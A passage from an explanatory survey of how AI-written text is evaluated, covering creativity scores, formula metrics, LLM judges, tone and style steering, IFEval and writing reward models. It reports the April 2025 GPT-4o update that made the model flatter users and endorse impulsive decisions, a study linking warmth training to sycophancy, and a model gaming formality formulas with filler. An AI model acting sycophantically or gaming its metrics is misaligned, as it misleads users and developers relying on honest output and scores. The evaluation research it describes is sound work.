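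Eight writing experts suggested 126 ways to look for these qualities in a story, and the researchers grouped them into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the story is free of clichés. Another is whether its turns are "both surprising and appropriate", which is close to the standard definition of creativity. The story's score is the number of tests it passes.

Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the magazine's plots, and the researchers had the models extend their drafts until they were nearly as long as the magazine's stories. Three experts judged each story, giving 2,016 answers. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5.

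The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41. Agreement was lowest, at 0.27, on whether a story was coherent and on whether it balanced scenes with summary. It was highest, at 0.66, on originality of theme and on whether the story had a second level of meaning. The experts agreed more on total scores, with a correlation of 0.69, probably partly because some of the chosen stories were much better than the rest, which makes it easier to agree on a ranking.

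Amabile's judges decide for themselves what counts as creative, whereas these experts received 14 questions and an explanation of each. The questions make a low score easier to understand, because a writer can see that the problem was the ending rather than the setting. Experts still need taste to decide whether an ending feels "natural and earned". The total score also gives every question the same weight, much like the adding-up rule that Sibley rejected.

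Some of the tests also have little to do with creativity. In Torrance's scheme, fluency is the number of ideas, but the five fluency tests for stories cover pacing, coherence, the ending, literary devices, and the balance of scene and summary. A competent story made of clichés, which would not be creative by the standard definition, could fail all three originality tests and the one on surprising turns and still pass the other ten.

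The scores describe models from 2023, which developers have long since replaced, and the human stories used for comparison were unusually strong. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that these stories were all highly literary, with no casual or mid-level human writing among them, which may exaggerate the gap.

Later work found that the gap depended on how people used the models. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models and writers from leading American writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight of these writers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage for quality by odds of nearly eight to one. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further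 on an author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage by odds of 1.87 to one. They judged quality and resemblance to the author, not creativity, so the result does not directly replace the 2023 scores. It does show that experts who rate a prompted model poorly may rate the same model higher after further training.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to report the same experiment, so its figures are not independent confirmation. It adds interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom lost confidence in their own judgment when they learned they had chosen AI text.

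### Measures that need no reader

Expert judging is slow. In the 2023 study, an expert needed about two hours for each group of four stories. Researchers who want to score thousands of texts therefore often use formulas, most of which measure how much a text differs from something else.

*Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it:

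perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely options. The river sentence would have low perplexity because the model can predict most of it. The random string would have far higher perplexity than the landlord example, so using perplexity alone to measure creativity would reward nonsense.

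*Distinct n-grams* measure repetition within a text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. "The box fell and the box broke" has seven words, five of them different, so its score for single words is 5/7, or 0.71. Longer texts repeat more words and score lower. A corrected version divides the number of different words by the number expected if the writer had drawn them evenly from the whole vocabulary:

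expected number = V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C]

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the length of the text in words. For a very short story of 300 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, the expected number of different words is about 296. If the story has 150 different words, the correction raises its ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51. The formula also assumes that every word is equally likely, but "the" appears in nearly every sentence.

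Researchers can also measure variety by counting n-grams across a whole set of texts. In the stories Ismayilzada and colleagues studied, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories written by people.

*Embedding diversity* applies the same idea to meaning. For a single story, a program computes an embedding for each sentence, finds the cosine similarity of every pair, and subtracts the average from 1. If a story's three sentences have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, its diversity is 0.5. A very low score suggests that the story repeats itself, and a very high one that its sentences are unrelated. The same calculation, applied to whole stories, measures how varied a set of stories is.

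The *Creativity Index* measures how much of a text's wording is not already on the web. For a given length L, the program finds every run of L or more words that also appears in a huge collection of web text, then calculates the share of words outside those runs. It adds up the shares for every L from 5 to 12, so the maximum is 8. Suppose a 20-word text contains one run of eight words found on the web and is otherwise new. The share of new words is 12/20, or 0.6, for lengths 5 to 8, and 1 for lengths 9 to 12. The index is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4.

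The index detects only borrowed wording, so the random string would get the full 8. A cliché in new words, such as "Hours drift downstream and haul our little rafts along", would also get 8 if nobody had published those runs of words before, even though the idea is borrowed.

Other formulas have less obvious faults. Ismayilzada and colleagues measure a story's novelty by calculating the average distance in meaning between its main words, then taking the absolute difference between that figure and the average for all the stories. A story whose words stick to one narrow subject can therefore score as high as one whose words range unusually widely.

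Experts' judgments confirm that new wording alone does not make writing creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers, who judged whether expressions were novel, made sense and suited their context. Expressions with rarer n-grams were more likely to count as creative, but about 91% of the expressions in the rarest quarter did not count as creative. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared four measures of creativity (the Creativity Index, perplexity, a measure of repeated sentence patterns and an LLM judge) and found limited consistency among them.

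Formulas do better when they measure something narrower. Modarres and colleagues built separate measures for originality, fluency and elaboration, which matched human ratings about as well as their best LLM judge did. Part of their originality measure compares each text with others on the same topic, which is closer to what Amabile asks her judges to do than searching the whole web is.

### Testing the measures against readers

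Tutone and colleagues compared formulas, an LLM judge and human readers on the same 200 stories. People wrote half of the stories on a Reddit forum where users respond to prompts. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each from other prompts on the same forum. The readers and the judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related dimensions, such as novelty, surprise, value and elaboration. They were given a written definition of each dimension but not told who wrote the stories.

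The formulas correlated only weakly with readers' ratings. Across all the stories, the Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with creativity ratings and no more than 0.11 with any other dimension. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers tended to rate predictable writing as slightly more effective. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration.

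The human ratings may explain some of this weakness. The study collected 441 evaluations from 115 people, or about 2.2 per story, and does not report how well the readers agreed. If two readers' ratings correlated at only 0.2, an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.35 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect measure of creativity could then reach a correlation of only about 0.6, the square root of 0.35. That much noise would lower a good measure's correlation, but it could not reduce it to 0.07.

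The LLM judge gave every AI story 5.00 for creativity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value, so its scores on those dimensions could not distinguish good AI stories from bad ones. Human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, also near the top of the scale. The judge's preference for AI writing was clearer on novelty, where human stories averaged 4.20 and AI stories 4.90.

Because identical scores cannot be ranked, Tutone and colleagues tested the judge's agreement with readers on the human stories alone. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of stories in the same order and 0 when they agree on the order as often as they disagree. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's scores for surprise were almost no guide to the readers' scores.

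The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024 that was well behind the best models by the time of the study. The researchers chose it so that others could repeat the work, and they acknowledge that stronger models may have different biases. Specially trained judges, such as those in LitBench, can do better than judges without that training. The result is therefore good evidence against using this model with this prompt, but weak evidence about LLM judges in general.

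Tutone and colleagues also conclude that readers and the judge understand creativity differently. Readers' creativity scores rose and fell with all ten other dimensions, especially originality, surprise and value, while the judge's followed elaboration most closely. The procedure may explain part of this difference. Each reader scored all 11 dimensions of a story together, so liking the story overall could raise every score, whereas the judge scored each dimension in a separate conversation.

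Readers rated the two groups of stories almost equally for creativity, at 3.16 for people and 3.27 for models, and chance could easily explain the difference. The models scored significantly higher on elaboration and on authenticity, which the study defines as a genuine and personal voice. But the human authors were amateurs on a forum, not *New Yorker* contributors, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers. Every story was available in English and Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones, so readers who chose Italian were judging a human author's personal voice from a model's wording.

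## Tone: measuring how a text sounds and whether that suits the reader

People rarely complain that a story is too creative, but a text can easily be too warm, too formal or too jokey. Take a university's message to a student who has failed an exam:

> You did not pass the statistics exam. Your mark was 41 and the pass mark is 50. You can retake the exam on 12 June if you register by 1 May.

A model asked for more warmth might write this instead:

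> I'm so sorry. I know how hard you worked for this and how much it meant to you. Please don't let one exam get you down. You are brilliant, and you will smash it next time!

Almost anyone would call the second message warmer, but it is worse. It leaves out the mark, the date of the retake and the deadline, and it only implies that the student failed. It also comments on how hard the student worked, which an automated system has no information about, and promises a pass, which nobody can guarantee.

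Evaluating tone therefore requires measuring both *expression*, which is how strongly a tone comes across, and *fit*, which is whether that strength suits the reader and the moment. In the geometry that Chang and colleagues use, fit is the distance between the text and the point the reader wants. If the student wants a warmth of 0.5, a message at 0.9 fits as poorly as one at 0.1, even though the message at 0.9 would rank higher on warmth alone.

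Starting the first message with "I'm sorry to tell you that" would probably suit most students better than either version. But a student who expected to fail may find even that tiresome, and one who is about to lose a place on the course may need much more. A rater who sees only the text can judge how it sounds, but has to know who will read it and why to judge whether it suits the reader.

"Tone" covers several attributes that can vary separately, mainly formality, politeness, warmth, confidence and humour. "Kindly note that the university refuses late registrations" is formal and polite but cold, while "Oh no, rotten luck!" is warm and informal. A low overall score for tone could mean that a message was too stiff, too chummy or too sure of itself, and the developer would not know which to change.

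Confidence is unusual among these attributes because the right amount can be partly checked against facts, which isn't possible for warmth or humour. If a model tells 100 students that they will certainly pass next time and only 60 do, it was overconfident, even if the students liked hearing it.

### Ways to measure expression

The cheapest measures count types of word. Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele proposed a well-known one in *Formality of Language* (1999). They reasoned that formal language spells things out for people who don't share the writer's situation, whereas informal language relies on words such as "you" and "it", which make sense only in context. Their formula adds the word classes typical of explicit writing and subtracts the others:

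F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is a percentage of the words in the text, so F runs from 0 to 100. "Unfortunately, you failed" consists of an adverb, a pronoun and a verb, so it scores 0, although it could appear in an official letter. "A fail for the clown in the back row" contains only nouns, articles, prepositions and an adjective, so it scores 100. Longer texts give less absurd results, but the formula still measures explicitness, which is only one part of formality, and does not account for insults such as "clown".

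A classifier can detect such words. Developers train it on thousands of texts that people have labelled, for example as joyful or angry, and it learns to predict the label of a new text. It usually returns a probability for each label. The probability for "joyful" estimates how likely the text is to be joyful, rather than how joyful it is. A sentence that is clearly but only mildly cheerful may therefore get a probability close to 1.

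Researchers can also ask people or an LLM judge to rate a tone on a scale, but the wording of the question matters. A clumsy message of condolence could score high on "How sad is this message?", which is about the text, and low on "How sad did it make you?", which is about the reader.

Another approach, borrowed from psychology, is to give the model a personality questionnaire, but this has worked badly. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave questionnaires designed for people to 244 models, and differences between the models explained only 3% of the variation in scores. Those questions may not have suited language models, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered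 them 30 times. The answers were highly consistent but did not match how the models behaved, so the questionnaire, like the count of hallucinations described earlier, was reliable but not valid. Evaluators therefore have to judge how a model sounds from what it writes for users.

### Turning up an emotion and asking readers

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether readers notice when researchers turn up an emotion inside a model. They started with about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and ran them through a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each layer of the model they recorded the activations, which are the numbers the layer passes on. The style vector for joy is the average activation for joyful comments minus the average across the other labels. While the model writes,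 the researchers add a multiple of this vector at every layer:

new activation = old activation + λ × style vector

The number λ works like a volume control. At zero the model writes as usual, and higher values should make the emotion stronger.

For each of 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, the model wrote texts for six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. The 190 raters were native English speakers who had passed a short test on recognising emotion in writing. For each prompt, ten raters read all the texts and rated each one from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. They were told to rate the emotion in the text rather than their own feelings.

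The table gives the average ratings for the intended emotion. The reliability columns show the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. The last column compares the ratings with an emotion classifier's scores.

| Emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at λ = 0.35 | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of ten raters' average | Correlation with classifier |
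|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.157 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. Average ratings from ten people were fairly reliable, but individual ratings were not, even though the question was only about what the text expressed. Such an average can show that a model sounds sadder to readers in general, but it poorly predicts how sad a particular student will find a message.

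The correlations with the classifier are weaker evidence than they seem. Each is calculated from only eight points, which pair the average rating with the average classifier score at each strength. Both averages tend to rise with λ, so a high correlation is easy to get and does not show that the classifier could pick the angrier of two texts. For anger, the correlation was 0.758, yet the classifier's anger score never got far above 0.2 out of 1, and it mostly classified the angry texts as disgusted. The abstract also presents the mean correlation of 0.776 as agreement about the quality of the texts, but it was calculated from ratings of emotion.

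Readers and the classifier also differed on emotions that Diallo and colleagues had not targeted. When the researchers turned up anger, readers also noticed more disgust and sadness, and when they turned up fear, readers noticed more sadness. The classifier's scores for most untargeted emotions stayed level or fell, so a developer who relied on it could miss the increases that readers noticed.

Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand once λ passed about 0.15 to 0.20. Comprehensibility fell most steeply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. Steering toward surprise made the texts less clear without making them sound any more surprised. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15 because of the comprehensibility ratings. Based on the emotion ratings alone, the best setting for disgust would have been the maximum.

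An LLM judge's scores for comprehensibility began to fall at about the same point as human raters' scores. This agreement is encouraging, although the judge was the same model that had written the texts. The human raters also had no definition of comprehensibility, so some may have marked texts down for bad grammar and others for difficult ideas.

### Which tone people choose

No one in that experiment had to judge whether an angry comment was a good answer to the prompt. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a tone suits readers by using choices people have already made. Its main example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. An LLM judge reads each pair and decides which answer shows more of a trait, such as formality. The researchers then check how often voters preferred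 that answer.

They combine two numbers into a measure called *strength*. Relevance is the share of pairs in which there is a choice to compare, without ties or failed judgments. Cohen's kappa compares the judge's choices with the voters', with chance agreement set at 50%:

strength = kappa × relevance

Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs of answers differ in formality, and voters chose the more formal answer in 240 of those 400, or 60%. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Relevance is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4, so strength is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A negative strength would mean that voters tended to choose the less formal answer.

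In a sample of 10,000 English conversations, the preferred tone depended on the task. The preference for formal language had a strength of 0.14 for résumés and cover letters, −0.08 for professional emails and about zero for songwriting. For personal pronouns such as "I" and "you", it was −0.10 in emails and 0.07 in songs. A test that rewarded formality in every task would therefore go against what people wanted from professional emails.

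These preferences are weak. A strength of 0.14 would mean that voters chose the more formal résumé 57% of the time if every pair differed in formality, or 64% of the time if only half did. Voters on résumés also favoured structured formatting, with a strength of 0.22, and longer answers, with 0.16, so some of the preference for formality may be a preference for structure or length.

Another problem with using votes to measure fit is that the voter may not be the reader. A person who asks a model for an email votes as the sender, but the tone has to suit the recipient. The sender may know the recipient well, or may guess wrong about what tone would suit them.

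Findeis and colleagues' method can also describe a model, by recording which answer in each pair the model wrote instead of which one voters preferred. If the model's answer is usually the more confident of the two, confidence gets a high strength for that model. The result depends on which other models it is compared with, so a model that seems confident next to hesitant ones may seem ordinary next to more confident ones.

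Commercial testers have begun to publish such profiles too. *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of its tests, includes AA-PersonalityBench, which assesses how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. It combines 30 judged personality traits into eight indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics of communication. Separating the judged traits from the measured characteristics is sensible because readers can then see which numbers rest on interpretation. The indexes need more care because combining traits can hide differences between models. If an index averaged warmth and humour, for example, a model with 50 for each would get the same result as one with 90 for warmth and 10 for humour, but a student who had just failed an exam would much prefer the second. A high trait score describes how a model sounds, and whether that is welcome depends on the user.

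### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can match its users' measured preferences and still have the wrong tone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

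OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) described the tests in more detail.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, including some about personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. None of OpenAI's tests before release tracked sycophancy specifically, and the company had not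 asked the experts to look for it. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the experts' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which record whether people liked what they got. Flattery is hard to detect this way because people often like it, and testing more users would not have fixed that. The student may well give a thumbs-up to the message that calls them brilliant, then discover in May that they missed the deadline.

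OpenAI had made the same mistake in training the update, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore helped to shape the model and then to clear it for release. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Its staff also mentioned other causes. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

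OpenAI then promised to change how it approves models. It said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each release;
- treat personality, along with hallucination, deception and reliability, as a possible reason to stop a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good;
- give more weight to experts who try the model by hand;
- let some users volunteer to test a model early, in certain cases.

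The second of these is the biggest change, since it would have let the experts' vague discomfort block the April update. The drawback is that such discomfort may be a real warning or just dislike of an unfamiliar style, and some of the testers in April were talking about style.

Making models colder would not have solved the problem either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026, *Same Voice, Different Lab*). Some may have wanted the flattery back, but others could reasonably have missed a friendly manner that did them no harm. Krishna and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had developed similar personalities, so people who dislike the usual tone may not find a very different one elsewhere.

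### Training a model to be warmer

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from it whether warmth itself makes a model less truthful. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher tested this directly in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025). They took five models of different sizes, including GPT-4o, and trained each on real conversations with the answers made warmer in tone but unchanged in factual content. They compared the warm models with the originals on questions with right answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

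The warm models' error rates were about seven percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user's message included a false belief, and to about 12 when the user said they were sad. The last result is the most worrying, because sad users are also the most likely to want warmth.

Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained some models to be colder, using the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so the warmth probably caused the errors, not the retraining. The warm models also kept nearly all of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen little sign of the problem.

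The experiment does not show that every warm model must be unreliable. A developer could train for warmth and accuracy together, for example by including many conversations in which a kind answer corrects the user. A doctor can comfort a frightened patient without agreeing that antibiotics will cure a virus. But if training rewards only warmth, a model may learn that warm writers tend to agree with the person they are comforting.

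### Testing what a tone displaces

A test of tone therefore also needs to measure whatever quality the tone is likely to weaken. A test of warmth would also measure accuracy, especially when the user is upset or mistaken. A test of confidence would also measure how often the confident statements are right, and a test of humour might measure whether readers still remember the important facts. The experiment on style vectors used ratings of comprehensibility for this purpose.

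The accuracy test that accompanies a test of tone should use the same kind of conversation. For the exam message, a researcher could have a model write to students who are in different moods, ask raters how well the warmth suits each student, and check separately that every message includes the result, the mark, the retake date and the deadline. Some of the students should also write something false, such as "At least I can register in June." A model that doesn't correct the error fails the accuracy test, even if its reply is kind enough to pass the test of tone.

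Reporting the two results separately is better than averaging them, because an average could let a very charming message make up for a missing deadline. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, makes a similar separation. An LLM judge reads simulated conversations and uses separate criteria to check whether the model does helpful things and whether it avoids harmful ones. Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Emotional support was among their common strengths. The best and worst models were 15.9 points apart on helpful behaviour and 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm, so comparing them on helpfulness alone would have missed the larger difference.

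## Choosing which preferences to test

A developer can't try a new training method on every preference a user might have, so they have to select a few *test preferences*. Researchers use these to find out whether a model or a training method can satisfy preferences. The selection matters most when the results are bad. If a shop asks the newly trained model for a warmer letter and an LLM judge finds the letter no warmer, either the model or the judge may have failed.

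That ambiguity is the main reason for starting with preferences that a rule can check. The argument has three steps:

1. Any measure of a taste-dependent preference can be wrong, so a low score may be the evaluator's fault.
2. A rule such as a word count doesn't make mistakes of that kind, so a low score is the model's fault.
3. A developer should therefore test a method on rule-based preferences first.

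An evaluator's mistakes can hide most of the difference between two methods. Suppose the new method produces a warmer letter 90% of the time and the old one 60% of the time, but the evaluator is right about only 70% of letters. It will pass 66% of the new method's letters (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 54% of the old method's. The measured difference is then 12 points instead of 30, and the new method seems to fail about a third of the time instead of a tenth. This assumes that the evaluator errs at random. If it tends to mistake length for warmth, a method that only makes letters longer could score higher than one that makes them warmer.

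The argument concerns only the order of testing. A developer who accepts it may still care far more about warmth than about word limits.

### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind. It has about 500 prompts, each containing one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A short program checks each instruction. Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid human evaluation, which is slow, expensive and hard to replicate, and LLM judges, which may be biased or not capable enough.

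IFEval scores responses by instruction and by prompt. Suppose a shop asks for a letter of under 40 words that mentions the courier twice, and the model keeps to the limit but mentions the courier once. Its instruction-level score is 50% because it followed one of the two instructions, but its prompt-level score is zero because it didn't follow both. Each score also has a strict version and a loose version, and the loose one doesn't penalize extras such as an opening line that announces the letter.

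Instruction-level and prompt-level scores can differ noticeably. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists strict scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, of 79.9% for instructions and 72.5% for prompts. The prompt-level score is more relevant to a user who needs every instruction followed.

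### Measuring how far a text moved

A response either follows an IFEval instruction or doesn't, but people also ask for changes of degree, such as making a text "slightly more formal" or "much shorter". Chang and colleagues used their four formulas to build a steerability test for such requests. They took 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and gave each one 32 different goals, which made 2,048 rewriting requests. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, chosen at random, so unusual combinations, such as more formal but shorter, came up as often as common ones.

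An unusual request like that also shows how the error splits when a user wants two changes at once. Suppose the shop's letter starts at 0.4 for formality and 0.6 for length. The shop wants 0.7 for formality and 0.2 for length, but the model returns a letter at 0.8 for formality and 0.5 for length.

- **Steering error.** The new letter is 0.1 too formal and 0.3 too long, so its distance from the goal is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
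- **Miscalibration.** The shop asked for a move of +0.3 in formality and −0.4 in length, which is a distance of 0.5. What remains to be done is −0.1 in formality and −0.3 in length. The part of this that lies in the requested direction is (−0.1 × 0.3 + −0.3 × −0.4) / 0.5 = 0.18. The letter therefore stopped 0.18 short, and its miscalibration is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36.
- **Side effects.** The rest of the error is at right angles to the requested direction, and comes to 0.26. The letter moved 0.41 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.26 / 0.41 = 0.63.

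The shop mentioned both attributes, so the side effect here is that the model added too much formality relative to how little it cut.

On the full test, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452. Picking levels at random would have given 0.770, and a perfect model would have scored zero. Larger models were better at moving the right distance, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, but they had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Models also struggled with requests that go against the usual pattern of English prose. Llama 3.3 had a median error of 0.535 when asked to make a text harder to read but less formal, or the reverse, compared with 0.404 when asked to raise or lower difficulty and formality together.

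More detailed prompts did little to reduce the side effects. Generating several drafts and keeping the best one worked better. With four drafts, the small Llama model had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore write better answers than it usually did. The experiment went up to 128 drafts per request, which was practical because a formula can score thousands of drafts with almost no computation.

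Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with the steering error as a penalty, using only reading difficulty and formality. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The earlier score was misleadingly low because the untrained model had returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, and unchanged text has no side effects. The trained model never returned the text unchanged.

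Some of what the model learned was specific to the formulas. One rewrite meant to be less formal described people as "all like super angry at this guy". Interjections rose from 0.1% to 7.4% of the words and adverbs from 4.3% to 14.2%. The formality formula subtracts both, so the rewrite's formality score fell by 17.3 points. The filler also lengthened the sentences, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. Most readers would agree that this rewrite is less formal, but a text can also get a low score without sounding casual, as "Unfortunately, you failed" showed.

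To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues used a small LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, to compare each original with its rewrite. The judge agreed with the formula on 73.3% of pairs for formality, 73.2% for reading difficulty, 67.0% for variety of vocabulary and 84.1% for length, where guessing would give 50%. Words can be counted exactly, so the disagreements on length suggest that the judge made mistakes. However, the prompt asked which text was "more verbose", and a long text can be free of padding, so the judge may sometimes have been right about verbosity when it disagreed with the formula about length. For formality, we can't tell from the comparison whether the judge or the formula was wrong.

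Step 2 of the argument therefore needs qualifying, because a rule that always counts correctly may still count the wrong thing. This hardly matters for a word limit, where the count is what the user asked for. A formality score is just as easy to compute, but someone still has to show that readers notice the differences it measures.

Other researchers directly test the subjective attributes that users care about. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of adjusting a model's internal activations so that it shows several attributes at once. The targets included empathy, humour and five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 0 to 10 on each target, and a second judge repeated the ratings for one complete set of results. With this approach, a humour score that does not rise could mean that the adjustment failed or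 that the judge did not recognise the humour. The concise tone offers a partial check on the judge, because a program can measure whether those answers got shorter. If the judge rates concision wrongly, its other ratings deserve less trust.

### Does success carry over to taste?

A developer who runs only IFEval has little reason to assume that a method that works for word limits will also work for warmth and humour. A model may be poor at counting words and good at jokes, or the other way round.

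Some training results show one ability improving without another. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training models on smaller sets of better examples improved their scores for knowledge and answer quality but not their IFEval scores, which were higher after training on all the data. Xu and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward model called Skywork raised its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 51.3 to 55.1, but lowered its strict prompt-level score on IFEval from 72.5% to 68.0%. Neither result isolates taste, since accurate answers also win on open-ended tests, but both suggest that it is risky to infer one ability from the other.

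The most direct evidence about taste concerns the evaluators that developers use in training. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether reward models and LLM judges can pick the better of two texts when neither has an obvious fault. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in genres from poems and scripts to product reviews and apology letters.

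The pairs of texts in the test came from 20 language models answering each writing request five times. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ too much in length.

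Reward models can reach 95% on the objective parts of RewardBench, a standard test in which the worse answer is often false or unsafe. On WritingPreferenceBench, where random guessing would score 50%, four *sequence-based* reward models averaged 52.7% and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Sequence-based models read a text and return a single number. *Generative* reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, reached 81.8%, according to the abstract.

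That last figure needs correcting because it comes from only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The three models' six results average about 65%. The best sequence-based model scored 62.6% in English, about the same as the larger of those two generative models (62.5%), so the two designs' scores overlap.

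The table of results also probably contains a copying error. Two unrelated sequence-based models, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, have the same English scores to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres. Leaving out both rows would raise the sequence-based average only to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds.

The claim that models' accuracy varies widely between genres is weaker. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but it was probably tested on only 11 pairs and got two right, since all but one of the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and the reward models and LLM judges have 336 genre scores between them, so a score this low could be due to chance.

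Length is another possible confound. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. The preferred texts also vary about three times as much in length. An evaluator that favours longer texts might therefore score a few points higher without recognising good writing.

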